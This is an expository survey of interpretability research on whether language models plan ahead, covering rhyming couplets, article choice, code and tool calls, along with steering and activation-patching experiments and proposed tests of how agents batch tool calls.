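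They also tried the intervention at different tokens, each time suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. Only the change at the line break affected the final word. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time. After an opening line about falling raindrops, injecting "green" led the model to write "And all the world is wet and green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word. Injecting "rabbit" in the same poem produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal more than the word.

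This is good evidence of planning even by Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition, because the early representation affected both the later word and the wording that prepared for it. How often models plan this way is less clear. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. For the rest, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tools had missed the plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, and their graphs gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

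A newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows signs of the same plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that turns a hidden state into readable text, and the text for this couplet indicated that the model was planning to end on "rabbit". On its own, such a description is weaker evidence than an intervention, because a language model writes it and could presumably produce a rhyme for "grab it" even if the hidden state contained no plan.

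### Planning and improvising in a small model

Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening line to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about 2 billion parameters. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They checked each prediction up to the word "tasty" and found no feature that met their criteria for planning. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab" and "must". Together these produced "habit", but the features that promoted the word had an effect only at the end of the line. Both models wrote a line that rhymes and makes some sense, so a reader couldn't tell from the text that only one had planned it.

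The same small model did plan some of its code. In one task it had to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the second item in each pair, the mark. Python counts from zero, so the code refers to the second item as `[1]`:

```
sorted(marks)                        sorts by the first item
sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])    sorts by the second item
```

The two lines are identical up to `marks`. The model then has to write either a closing bracket or a comma, and the comma is useful only if a sorting rule follows. Nainani and colleagues found a feature at the word `sorted` that already promoted the later "1". When they suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket, "1" never appeared, and the program failed its tests. The model had written the comma because of a token it would write several tokens later.

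This feature was in the network's first layer, where the model has done very little computation. The plan was probably a learned association between sorting and a common way of writing the rule, rather than the result of weighing alternatives. But it still passed through a representation of a later token, unlike a shortcut that goes directly from the request to the comma.

In total, the team examined 60 programming tasks that the model had solved. It planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11, while the other 36 didn't receive either label. The base version of the model, which hadn't been trained to follow instructions, solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It could still plan, but not always well. One task asked for the tetrahedral numbers, which follow the formula

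$$\frac{n(n+1)(n+2)}{6}$$

The base model had features promoting the "2" in this formula, but it also had features promoting a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect formula. Suppressing the minus sign was enough to make the model write the correct one. A model can therefore plan and still get the answer wrong, so poor performance on a task isn't evidence that the model is improvising.

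### "An" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning over a much shorter distance. They gave Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun to come, in this case "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the models in between improved steadily with size.

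At the word "is", the largest model had active features for "accountant", which activated further features that promoted "an". Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero on sentences the model had got right, and "an" became less likely. On sentences the model had got wrong, they multiplied the features by five, and "an" became much more likely. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they had the beginnings of the same mechanism. These mid-sized models had far fewer of the relevant features active when they failed than when they succeeded. Boosting random features didn't help.

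These interventions had little effect on sentences that needed "a". Because "a" is far more common than "an" in English, a model can usually produce it without planning the noun first. The plan matters when the sentence needs "an".

The "accountant" features raised the probability of "an" mostly through intermediate features. The researchers tested whether the effect was instead direct, a side effect of the two words often appearing together, by boosting the "accountant" features again while holding all the others fixed. This blocked any indirect route to the output and made the effect much weaker.

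Another of their tasks is harder to explain by supposing that the model treats a phrase like "an accountant" as a single unit, like a long word. The task begins "There were 5 dogs but 4 left," and the model has to choose between "there is" and "there are" before it writes the number. The 14-billion-parameter model used features for the coming "1" to make this choice. Smaller models could do the subtraction but didn't use the result to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

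### Where models get the rhyme from

Planning the word after an article is easier than planning a line of verse, which the Qwen3 models mostly failed to do. The largest model ended about 60% of its couplets with a perfect rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen traced how it rhymed and found little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to attend to the end of the first line and copy its rhyme sound.

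The researchers weakened the features for one sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. In the larger models, about 40% of lines then ended in the new rhyme. To test whether the rest of the line had adapted, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and altered lines and had the model finish each with the intervention still on. The model was equally likely to produce the new rhyme from either line, so the intervention had changed the last word but hadn't made the preceding words lead to the new rhyme any better. There were a few local exceptions, such as features for "night" that became active early enough to produce the phrase "in the night".

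Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and used the difference as a steering vector. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they added

$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}}\big)$$

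at a single token. In one couplet, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If the second line had been written towards its rhyme, its wording alone should suggest that rhyme. In every model it did so more often than chance, and steered lines did about as well as ordinary ones. Steering towards a different answer to a question also changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Maar and colleagues therefore call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

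Both these results and those of Hanna and Ameisen fit a model that starts its line freely and prepares the rhyme late, though they seem to contradict each other. Hanna and Ameisen left the steering on, so the model still had strong information about the new rhyme and could have reached it from almost any wording. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the wording could point to the rhyme, and three or four words such as "bathed in a golden" may be enough. Their test can therefore detect a little preparation near the end of the line that Hanna and Ameisen's would probably miss. Maar and colleagues also found that two attention heads, the components that move information between positions, carried much of the rhyme information in Gemma2 9B and mostly affected the output towards the end of the line.

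The position of the intervention also matters. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but this result is hard to interpret. If the line ends in "wing" and researchers change the hidden state there, the model may continue as if the line had ended in "light". Even a model that doesn't plan ahead would then rhyme with "light". A hidden state at the line break is more informative, because the model computes it after reading the rhyme word. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

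### Readable at the line break but rarely used

Ma and Rui compared the two positions directly in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme in the largest model of each family. They then patched hidden states between pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". A successful patch at the word "fright" made the model finish its line with "someone would appear".

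At the line break, patching worked in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. At the best layer, 63% of its lines used the other prompt's rhyme. The 95% interval is wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs of prompts, and their rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Patching all the layers at once gave 67% for Gemma-3-27B and at most 7% for every other model. Llama-3.1-70B, more than twice as large, reached 2% at the line break but 75% at the last word of the first line. Its hidden states at the line break contained the rhyme, but the model relied on that earlier word instead. In Ma and Rui's terms, it had a planning-compatible representation at the line break but no causally active site there.

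In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and stopped working at about layer 30, where patching the line break started to work. Copying the output of five attention heads reproduced about 90% of the effect, while random sets of heads did nothing. The model had moved the rhyme from the last word to the line break and then used it there. But the information it moved may have been the sound of the rhyme rather than a chosen word like "rabbit". The prompts also contained the start of the second line, for example "and hoped that", so the experiment couldn't show whether the model would have opened the line differently.

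In the smallest models, an intervention can look successful without changing a plan. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) ran a version of the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a rhyme word at the line break strongly affected the wrong word. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme at the end didn't change to match it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", starts with the injected "around" but still ends on the poem's original rhyme.

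Jacopin then patched the whole hidden state at the line break in Gemma 2 2B, using pairs of poems that differed only in the word that set the rhyme. The next line ended with the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be chance. The hidden states at the line break did differ between the two poems, so they carried information about the rhyme word, but patching them had no detectable effect on the rhyme about six words later.

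### Why the results differ

| Study | Models | Rhyme changed from the line break? | Did earlier words adapt to the new rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes | Yes |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No sign of a plan there | No |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | Changed from the end of the first line | Rarely |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Clearly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | Yes, by the missing-word test |
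| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | No | No new rhyme to adapt to |

Model size explains part of this. Two teams using different methods found no rhyme planning in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, while the 9-billion-parameter version responded to steering at the line break. But Llama-3.1-70B didn't respond there and the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did, so something else about the architecture or training must matter, though Ma and Rui don't identify what.

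Some of the disagreement is about terminology. Nearly everyone who intervened on the last word of the first line could change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues count this as forward planning, whereas Ma and Rui describe it as a model conditioning on the rhyme word. Ma and Rui's stricter description seems better here, because a model that chose its rhyme at the last moment would react to the intervention in the same way.

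The results also depend on the method, especially for steering. Jacopin found that the best steering strength varied 25-fold between set-ups. In one model, injecting a different feature raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the starting probability, though the resulting probability was still only about 0.009. Lindsey and colleagues didn't publish the steering strength they used, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat their experiment on Claude. The two studies also chose features differently. Lindsey and colleagues traced back from a word the model had written, while Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words, which could miss a plan stored in some other form. Patching requires neither features nor a steering strength, so its failure in Gemma 2 2B makes a hidden plan there less likely. Jacopin still sees the result as limiting where the Claude finding applies, not refuting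 it, since Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably hundreds of times larger.

### Counting down to a stopping point

Deciding when to end a batch of tool calls may be more like writing to a set length than choosing a rhyme. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences of an exact length with a given last word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model almost always succeeded at lengths up to about 10 words.

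Researchers paired requests for a short and a long sentence that happened to begin the same way. They stopped the long sentence just before the point where the short one would end, and replaced the hidden state that stored the requested length with the one from the short request. The model then strongly favoured "telescope" as the next word, which would have ended the sentence early. Three attention heads read the length from the request, and their combined output grew as the end approached. The same heads were also active when the prompt didn't state a length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would have the same length, and patching the hidden states at the ends of the first two changed where it predicted the third would stop.

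A model might track the number of remaining calls in the same way, but this wouldn't necessarily favour the advance-plan account. The countdown repeatedly compares the current position with a target as the model writes. If the target is a list of cities in the request, checking it after each call is what the one-at-a-time account describes. In the "telescope" experiment, the user also supplied the length, so the patch changed the model's reading of the request, not a length it had chosen.

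### From rhymes to tool calls

Most of the open models wrote the second line of a couplet and went back to the first line when they needed the rhyme. This is much like the one-at-a-time account of a batch of tool calls, in which a model writes the Paris call and then returns to the request to find Tokyo. Claude 3.5 Haiku shows that a language model can also choose something before it starts writing, and that this choice can shape the text.

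The strongest evidence of planning in Claude was that "like" disappeared along with "rabbit". A rhyme constrains the words before it. The Paris and Tokyo batch can't provide similar evidence because the two lookups are independent. Even if a model had planned both calls, removing an early representation of Tokyo should leave the Paris call unchanged.

Other batches do allow the stricter test. Suppose a user asks what research has found about coffee and health, and the model sends two searches, "coffee health benefits" and "coffee health risks". "Benefits" makes sense in the first search because the second will cover the risks. If the model were making only one search, "coffee health effects" would be a better query. Researchers could suppress features for "risks" before the first call and see whether the first search became broader. If it did, "benefits" would depend on the second search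 as "an" depends on "accountant". The model couldn't recover "risks" from the request, since the user mentioned neither benefits nor risks.

The couplet experiments also suggest a check for the simpler batch. If researchers inject a representation of London just before the first call, the model may look up London first, as Gemma 2 2B put the injected word at the start of its line. That would show only that the intervention can influence the next choice. For the result to support the advance-plan account, the model should still look up Paris first, then London instead of Tokyo.

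Models may plan tool calls better than they plan rhymes. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and question answering rely on different circuits within one model, so planning in one task is weak evidence about planning in another. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training gives a model little reason to plan, because the model always sees the correct preceding text, even where its own choice would have been wrong. In reinforcement learning on its own output, a model has to continue from its earlier choices, which may reward planning more. Developers often train agents this way on tasks that involve tools, but few models get much practice at completing couplets.

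## Interventions on the decision to call tools

Many agents open a tool call with a special marker, so the first token of a reply shows whether the model is calling a tool or writing ordinary text. This makes the decision to call a tool much easier to study than the choice of a rhyme several words ahead. Several teams have changed this decision by intervening on hidden states, and one has redirected calls from one tool to another. These experiments are closer to an agent's work than experiments on rhyming couplets, but nearly all of them change the next thing the model writes, whereas a plan for a batch of calls also covers the later calls.

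### Changing one verb

An agent's prompt contains hundreds of tokens of instructions, tool definitions and formatting rules, any of which might affect whether the model calls a tool. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) kept all of these fixed and changed only one verb in the request. They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, with its written reasoning switched off. The model had one tool, for writing files. It called the tool when the request began "Save the function body in solve.py", but replied in text when "Explore" replaced "Save".

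The team built 500 pairs of prompts, keeping only those where the verb changed whether the model called the tool. They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and held back 200 for testing. They patched hidden states from the "save" run into the "explore" run, one layer and one position at a time. In the lower layers the patch worked at the verb, and in the higher layers it worked at the last prompt token. At layer 24, about two thirds of the way through the network, patching the last prompt token made the model call the tool on every held-out prompt.

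They then averaged the difference between the two hidden states at that layer and position:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\left(h_i^{\text{call}} - h_i^{\text{text}}\right)$$

Gong and colleagues call $\mu_\Delta$ the tool-call vector. Adding it to the hidden state on held-out "explore" prompts raised the tool-call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it on "save" prompts lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. However, the team had selected these prompts for a clean contrast. In a separate check, adding a random vector of the same length at layer 24 produced calls on 18.7% of prompts, so a disturbance of that size has some effect regardless of its direction.

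The vector also worked on prompts very different from those it came from. After the team adjusted its length, it gave the same complete control over web searches, database queries and emails. Subtracting it removed 93.1% of calls on requests without an instruction verb, such as questions beginning "Is it true that". The hardest test used conversations from τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark, with 16 to 43 tools and thousands of tokens of history. Subtracting the vector suppressed 36.7% of calls, compared with 1.5% for a random vector, and adding it turned 70.0% of text turns into calls, compared with 0.0%. In six other models, the vector suppressed between 61.3% and 97.0% of calls and turned between 7.5% and 92.0% of text turns into calls. The vector clearly affects tool calling in real conversations, but at this strength it often doesn't override the rest of the model's computation.

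### A default to call

Gong and colleagues removed parts of the prompt and measured how likely Qwen3-8B was to begin its response with a tool call, using neutral verbs such as "handle" and analysis verbs such as "explore". They found that "save" mostly preserves the model's existing tendency to call a tool rather than creating it, while "explore" suppresses that tendency.

| What the prompt contained besides the request | Neutral verb | Analysis verb |
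|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool definitions and call format | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Role instructions and call format | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Role instructions and tool definitions | about 0% | about 0% |
| Call format only | 100.0% | 99.5% |

In the last row, the prompt explained how to write a tool call but defined no tools, and the model still opened a call almost every time. The model calls tools by default only when it has a task, since empty messages and unrelated questions produced no calls.

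The team broke down the activity in layers 20 to 23 into features to see how an analysis verb overrides the default. Features more active on analysis requests contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of request as features more active on "save" requests. This imbalance appeared in all seven models, at ratios from 1.3 to 3.3. Many of the features more active on analysis requests respond to text suggesting that a tool is unnecessary, and they push against the tool-call vector. Switching off five features, out of about 655,000, raised the call rate on analysis requests from 0% to 25.5%.

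This strongly supports the template account, in which a standard piece of formatting text creates a tendency to call tools and words in the request can suppress it. A model that considered what a call would achieve would be unlikely to open one when no tools are defined.

An instruction, an indirect question and a long conversation all affect the output through the same internal state. Changing that state changes what the model does, even when the prompt stays the same. But the state concerns the next token. A batch of one call and a batch of three start with the same marker, so the tool-call vector doesn't need to distinguish between them.

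A default to call tools suggests another explanation for the missing flight booking. The model may tend to keep calling tools, while something about "the warmer city" suppresses the booking until the temperatures arrive. Gong and colleagues tested the vector only at the start of a turn, so nobody knows whether the same default operates between calls. An easy first experiment would be to subtract the vector just after the Paris call. If the model then ended its turn without looking up Tokyo, it would probably be using one mechanism to start and continue a batch. That result would fit the one-at-a-time account but wouldn't rule out a plan, because the subtraction could also suppress a planned call.

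### Turning the call rate up and down

Other teams have used similar vectors to correct models that call tools too rarely or too often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *ASA* that a probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B could almost perfectly separate requests that needed a tool from those that didn't, yet the model failed to call one for over 80% of the requests that needed one. Their method adds a vector once, at the last prompt token, when the probe is confident that the request needs a tool, and subtracts it when the probe is confident that it doesn't. This raised the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary calls, from 0.18 to 0.50 and cut the rate of unnecessary calls from 15% to 5%.

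Inserting text can have a similar effect. Sun and colleagues used their probe to choose a short sentence and inserted it at the start of the model's output to encourage or discourage a call. A steering vector may therefore work much like an extra cue in the text.

In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *SchemaFill*, derived the vector from the model's own tendency to call tools. They ranked a few thousand questions by how likely the model was to begin with a tool call, then subtracted the average hidden state for the lowest-ranked questions from the average for the highest-ranked ones. Subtracting twice this vector reduced the call rate to zero in all five models they tested. Adding twice the vector raised the rate to 100% in four of them and from 7% to 82% in the fifth, Qwen3-4B.

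Steering barely affected which tool Qwen3-4B chose. With the vector added, all its calls on factual questions still went to the search tool, and 99% of its calls on arithmetic questions went to the calculator. The decisions about whether to call a tool and which one to call therefore seem at least partly separate in the model. Stronger steering also raised accuracy on obscure factual questions from 29% without searches to 56% at an average of about 1.1 searches per question.

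The team added the vector at every token position, which made a call more likely each time the model could open one. That average is therefore not evidence of a planned number of searches.

In an earlier study, *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, the same group (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to controlling the number of calls. They had models write a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search" before each step, and intervened whenever a heading was about to appear. On maths problems, Mistral-7B's average fell from 3.90 calls to 0.56, and its accuracy from 13.3% to 11.8%. A different intervention, which removed the direction that suppressed calls from the hidden state, raised the average to 4.82.

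A sevenfold drop looks like control over a total, but a repeated local decision can explain it. If a model makes another call with probability $p$ at each step and otherwise stops, the average number of calls is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

An average of 3.90 requires $p$ to be about 0.80, and an average of 0.56 requires it to be about 0.36. Lowering that one probability would be enough to produce the drop, even if the model never represented a total. The model also received results between its calls, so it didn't make them as a batch.

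### Redirecting a call to another tool

The tool vectors that Wu and colleagues built from a few example requests were unconvincing as readouts, because a text encoder often did as well. They are more informative as interventions. To redirect a call from tool $a$ to tool $b$, the team changed the hidden state at the last prompt token:

$$h \leftarrow h + 0.7\,(\bar{h}_b - \bar{h}_a)$$

Here $\bar{h}_a$ and $\bar{h}_b$ are the two tool vectors. The prompt already contained the opening of the call, up to the quotation mark before the tool's name, so the next token would start a name and the model didn't have to decide whether to call a tool.

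With 15 tools, there are $15 \times 14 = 210$ ordered pairs of an original tool and a target tool. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, steering at the last layer made the model write the target tool's full name in 56% to 78% of these pairs. Without steering, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and steering with random vectors switched the call in at most three pairs.

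Most target tools didn't suit the request, so these figures measure how well steering controls which tool the model calls, not whether the choice is good. On the request "Set alarm for 7am", steering Gemma 3 4B from the alarm tool to the directions tool produced a call for a route from "current location" to "nearest hospital". The call left out the time and had arguments that fit the new tool, which might suggest that steering had replaced a plan for the whole call.

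As a control, Wu and colleagues wrote the target tool's name into the prompt and let the model continue without steering. On the 23 pairs where steering had switched the name in Llama 3.1 8B, steering and the control each produced 13 calls with the correct argument names. The model can evidently adapt the arguments from the name alone, so it probably doesn't rely on an earlier plan for them.

### The first-token limit

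A hidden state at one position can influence later positions only through the layers above it. The last layer has none above it, so steering there changes only the scores for the next token. The model then computes the following token from the original prompt and the token it just wrote. For example, if steering produces "book", the model completes `book_flight` without further steering.

Steering a model toward a different tool fails when the two tools' names start with the same token. Four of the 15 tools have names that begin with "get", one each for weather, news, directions and share prices. If researchers try to turn a weather lookup into a call to `get_news`, steering makes the token "get" more likely, but the model would have started with "get" anyway. It then continues with "weather", because the user asked about the weather.

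The number of pairs that can switch follows from this. Eleven tools have a unique first token, and each can be the target for requests that belong to any of the other 14. For each of the 11 tools outside the "get" group, steering can produce "get", but the model will then complete it in only one way, so it can reach at most one of the four "get" tools. No request for a "get" tool can switch to another "get" tool. The maximum is therefore

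$$11 \times 14 + 11 \times 1 + 0 = 165$$

This ceiling is 165 of the 210 pairs (78.6%), and it depends on how the models completed "get" in these runs. The three strongest models switched 161 to 163 pairs, close to the ceiling. Renaming the tools so that each had a unique first token raised the number of switches in Gemma 3 4B from 119 to 187.

This limit is much more serious for a batch of calls. The Tokyo call begins about twenty tokens after the end of the prompt, so last-layer steering at the end of the prompt can affect it only by changing the text of the Paris call. This steering therefore cannot test whether the model has stored a plan for Tokyo.

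### Steering in the middle layers

Later layers process a change made in a middle layer, so the change can influence more than the next token. Wu and colleagues also steered at middle layers to test whether steering affects the choice of tool or only makes the tool's name more likely. They compared their steering direction with an "output direction", which they built from the weights that turn the last hidden state into a score for the first token of the target tool's name. The output direction raises that score and carries no other information about the tool. The table shows how many of the 210 pairs each direction switched when the changes were of equal size.

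| Model | Middle layer: steering direction | Middle layer: output direction | Last layer: steering direction | Last layer: output direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 92 | 2 | 119 | 136 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 125 | 45 | 150 | 165 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53 | 6 | 125 | 159 |

At the last layer, raising the score of a tool's name worked better than steering, but at the middle layers steering worked better. Removing the part of the steering direction that lined up with the tools' output directions left at most two switches in tool choice in any model at the last layer, while at least 92% of the switches remained at the middle layers. So the middle-layer direction affects something that later layers use to choose a name.

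That is good evidence that the model represents its choice of tool before it converts the choice into a word. It is weaker evidence of planning, because the model writes that word next. To test whether the models plan further ahead, Wu and colleagues compared cases where steering had made the model write "get" with unsteered runs that began with the same token. Any difference in the rest of the name had to come from the earlier change to the hidden state. Gemma named the intended tool 33 times with steering and 14 times without, Qwen 20 and 12, and Llama 19 and 14. Only Gemma's gain was clear, so the result did not meet the team's criterion of a clear gain in two models. Even a confirmed effect would show planning only as far as the end of one tool's name.

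Steering an argument from "Tokyo" to "Paris" while keeping the same tool left every argument unchanged in 30 trials on Gemma 3 4B. The request still contained "Tokyo", so the model could copy it when it reached the argument. The steering was applied only at the last prompt token, not at the position of the argument itself. Anyone who tries to change the second call in a batch will face the same problem, because the model can recover whatever the intervention removed from the request.

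### What remains untested

Together, these experiments let researchers control whether a model calls a tool and, within limits, which tool it calls next. A search found no experiment that intervenes on hidden states to change how many more calls follow in the same turn, what the second call will be, or which call the model delays until results arrive.

Two results concern only the model's next tool call, not the calls after it. Wu and colleagues steered calls in stored conversations and switched 29% to 40% of them, depending on the model, even at the fourth call or later. They intervened when the model was about to write that call. *SPORK* (2026) describes a way to guess a call before the model has finished reasoning. The method forces Qwen3-32B to open a call right after its first token and compares the result with the call it eventually makes. On GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, the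 tool's name matched 98.3% of the time, but the full arguments matched only 7.6% of the time. Argument matches rose to 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. The name may be predictable early because the model has settled on it or because the task makes one tool the obvious choice.

### Patching between two calls and three

Gong and colleagues' method of changing one word could be extended to study batch size. Suppose the weather tool accepts one city per call and the user writes, "I'm visiting Paris, Tokyo, Rome and Lima. Check the weather in the first three cities." The correct batch has three calls, or two if "three" is changed to "two". Both batches are identical until the end of the Tokyo call, so a patch applied before that point can't change the number of calls if it affects only the next token.

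Researchers would switch off written reasoning and keep the pairs that the model handles correctly. They would store the hidden states from the "two" run, insert one of them into the "three" run at the same position, and let the model continue. For a position $q$, the effect of the patch is

$$E_q = P(\text{Rome call}) - P(\text{Rome call} \mid h_q \leftarrow h'_q)$$

where $h'_q$ is the hidden state from the "two" run. An effect near 1 means that the patch removes the Rome call, and an effect near 0 means that it makes no difference. The one-at-a-time and advance-plan accounts disagree about where the effect should appear.

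| Position of the patch | One-at-a-time account | Advance-plan account |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | Rome call stays | Rome call disappears |
| End of the Paris call | Rome call stays | Rome call disappears if the model has carried its plan forward to this point |
| End of the Tokyo call | Rome call disappears | Rome call probably disappears |

If the model decides on calls one at a time, swapping the two runs' hidden states at the end of the Paris call should change nothing, because both runs still need another call. The runs differ only after the Tokyo call, when just one of them needs another. If swapping the states has no effect even at that point, the experiment is probably flawed.

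The template account predicts that the effect should depend on familiar cues, but it doesn't specify where the effect should appear. The results should match the advance-plan column if "three" triggers a pattern for the whole batch at once, and the other column if the pattern unfolds call by call. To test this dependence on cues, researchers could average the difference between the "three" and "two" runs to get a vector for batch size, then add it to requests that involve invented tools or contain no number. The vector should still add a call if it represents the number of calls, but not if it is tied to the word "three". The tool-call vector passed similar tests for the decision to call tools at all.

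If patching the last prompt token removes the Rome call, researchers would still need to check whether the patch changed how the model represents the request. They could apply the same patch but start the model's reply with "You asked about the weather in". If the model then lists all three cities, its representation of the request is intact. If it lists only two, the missing Rome call isn't evidence of a changed plan.

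A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model might have a plan but restore the missing call by attending to the word "three" again. Researchers could block attention from the call tokens to that word, and check that the unpatched model still writes three calls with that block in place. The plan might also be spread over several positions or layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports that, in two models, replacing a hidden state at a single layer had almost no effect, while replacing it through all the later layers produced the target answer on every prompt. This is a reason to patch more than one layer. For this experiment, hidden states from a matched run are better evidence than a steering vector, which could change the answer without recreating the hidden state that the model would naturally have had.

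### Patching which call has to wait

The flight request can provide a similar test for dependencies. A simple version would compare a flight to "the warmer city" with a flight to "the larger city". The model already knows that Tokyo is larger than Paris, so in the second case it could book at once. But the batches would then differ in size, and a successful patch might have changed only the number of calls. Adding a hotel keeps the number the same:

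```
request A: check the weather in Paris and Tokyo, book a flight to
           the warmer city and a hotel in the larger one
first turn: weather in Paris, weather in Tokyo, hotel in Tokyo
waits:      flight

request B: check the weather in Paris and Tokyo, book a flight to
           the larger city and a hotel in the warmer one
first turn: weather in Paris, weather in Tokyo, flight to Tokyo
waits:      hotel
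```

Both first turns contain three calls and begin with the same two lookups. Researchers would patch hidden states from request B into the run for request A. If the advance-plan account is right, a patch at the last prompt token should make the model book a flight after the lookups instead of a hotel, even though request A ties the flight to a temperature the model doesn't have. If the one-at-a-time account is right, patching there or at the end of the Paris call should have no effect, and only a patch at the end of the Tokyo call should change the booking. The check on how the model reads the request is needed here too, because the patch might only have swapped "warmer" and "larger".

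A clear success at the last prompt token would meet only the forward half of Hanna and Ameisen's definition. It would still show that the model had computed, before writing any calls, which booking could go ahead.

Researchers can test the template account before patching. If the model has learned to make no bookings until its lookups return, it will hold back both the flight and the hotel in both versions. Those pairs would be useless for patching, so researchers would drop them, but they should report how many. A model that nearly always waits, even when it could name the larger city without a lookup, is probably following a general rule about bookings rather than tracking which call depends on which result.

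## When the plan is written down

In several systems, the model writes a plan as text before it makes any calls, so researchers can read the plan without patching hidden states. The designers mostly wanted to save time and money. The calls may follow from the written plan, but researchers still have to explain how the model produced it and determine whether the calls depend on it.

### Placeholders for missing results

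An early and influential design for agents, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, makes a call, reads the result and writes the next thought. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, split this loop into three parts. A planner writes every step before any tool has run, a worker runs the tools, and a solver reads the plan and the results and writes the answer. Because the planner has no results yet, it writes labels where they will go. A plan in this style for the flight request might be:

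```
#E1 = get_weather(Paris)
#E2 = get_weather(Tokyo)
#E3 = ask_model(which city is warmer, given #E1 and #E2?)
#E4 = book_flight(#E3)
```

Unlike the ordinary tool-calling format, a written plan lets the model write the booking straight away, with labels to record what each step depends on. GPT-3.5 was 4.4 percentage points more accurate with ReWOO than with ReAct, averaged over six sets of questions.

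Much of this ability may be a learned pattern. The worked examples in ReWOO's prompt consist of stock phrases such as "Find out ..." and "Calculate ...". The team also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 of GPT-3.5's plans, after which it could plan about as well as GPT-3.5. This result is consistent with learning a pattern, although a model could also learn from such examples how to work out dependencies.

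Kim, Moon and colleagues added parallel execution in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023). The planner in their system, LLMCompiler, writes numbered tasks with placeholders such as `$1`. A "task fetching unit" replaces each placeholder with the real result and sends out each task as soon as its inputs are ready. This unit is ordinary software, so the model doesn't write the calls a second time and can't depart from its plan when they are sent. The planner can also stream its tasks, so the Paris lookup may be running before the planner has written the booking task.

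### Sorting calls into layers

Once a plan lists its dependencies, a short algorithm can work out the batches. Arthur Kahn published the standard method in 1962. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, write one round of it as

$$V_s = \{\, l \in V : \deg^-(l) = 0 \,\}, \qquad G \leftarrow G \setminus V_s$$

where $G$ is the dependency graph, $V$ is the set of calls still in it, and $\deg^-(l)$ is the number of arrows that lead into call $l$. Each round sends every call with no incoming arrows, waits for the results, and deletes those calls and their outgoing arrows.

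Suppose the user also wants a taxi to the airport in time for the flight. The agent needs both temperatures before it can book the flight, and it needs the departure time from that booking before it can order the taxi.

| Round | Calls left, with the number each is waiting for | Calls sent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris 0, Tokyo 0, flight 2, taxi 1 | Paris, Tokyo |
| 2 | flight 0, taxi 1 | flight |
| 3 | taxi 0 | taxi |

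The number of rounds equals the number of calls in the longest chain of dependencies, here a lookup, the flight and the taxi. If two calls depended on each other, neither count would reach zero and the algorithm would get stuck, so the graph can't contain loops.

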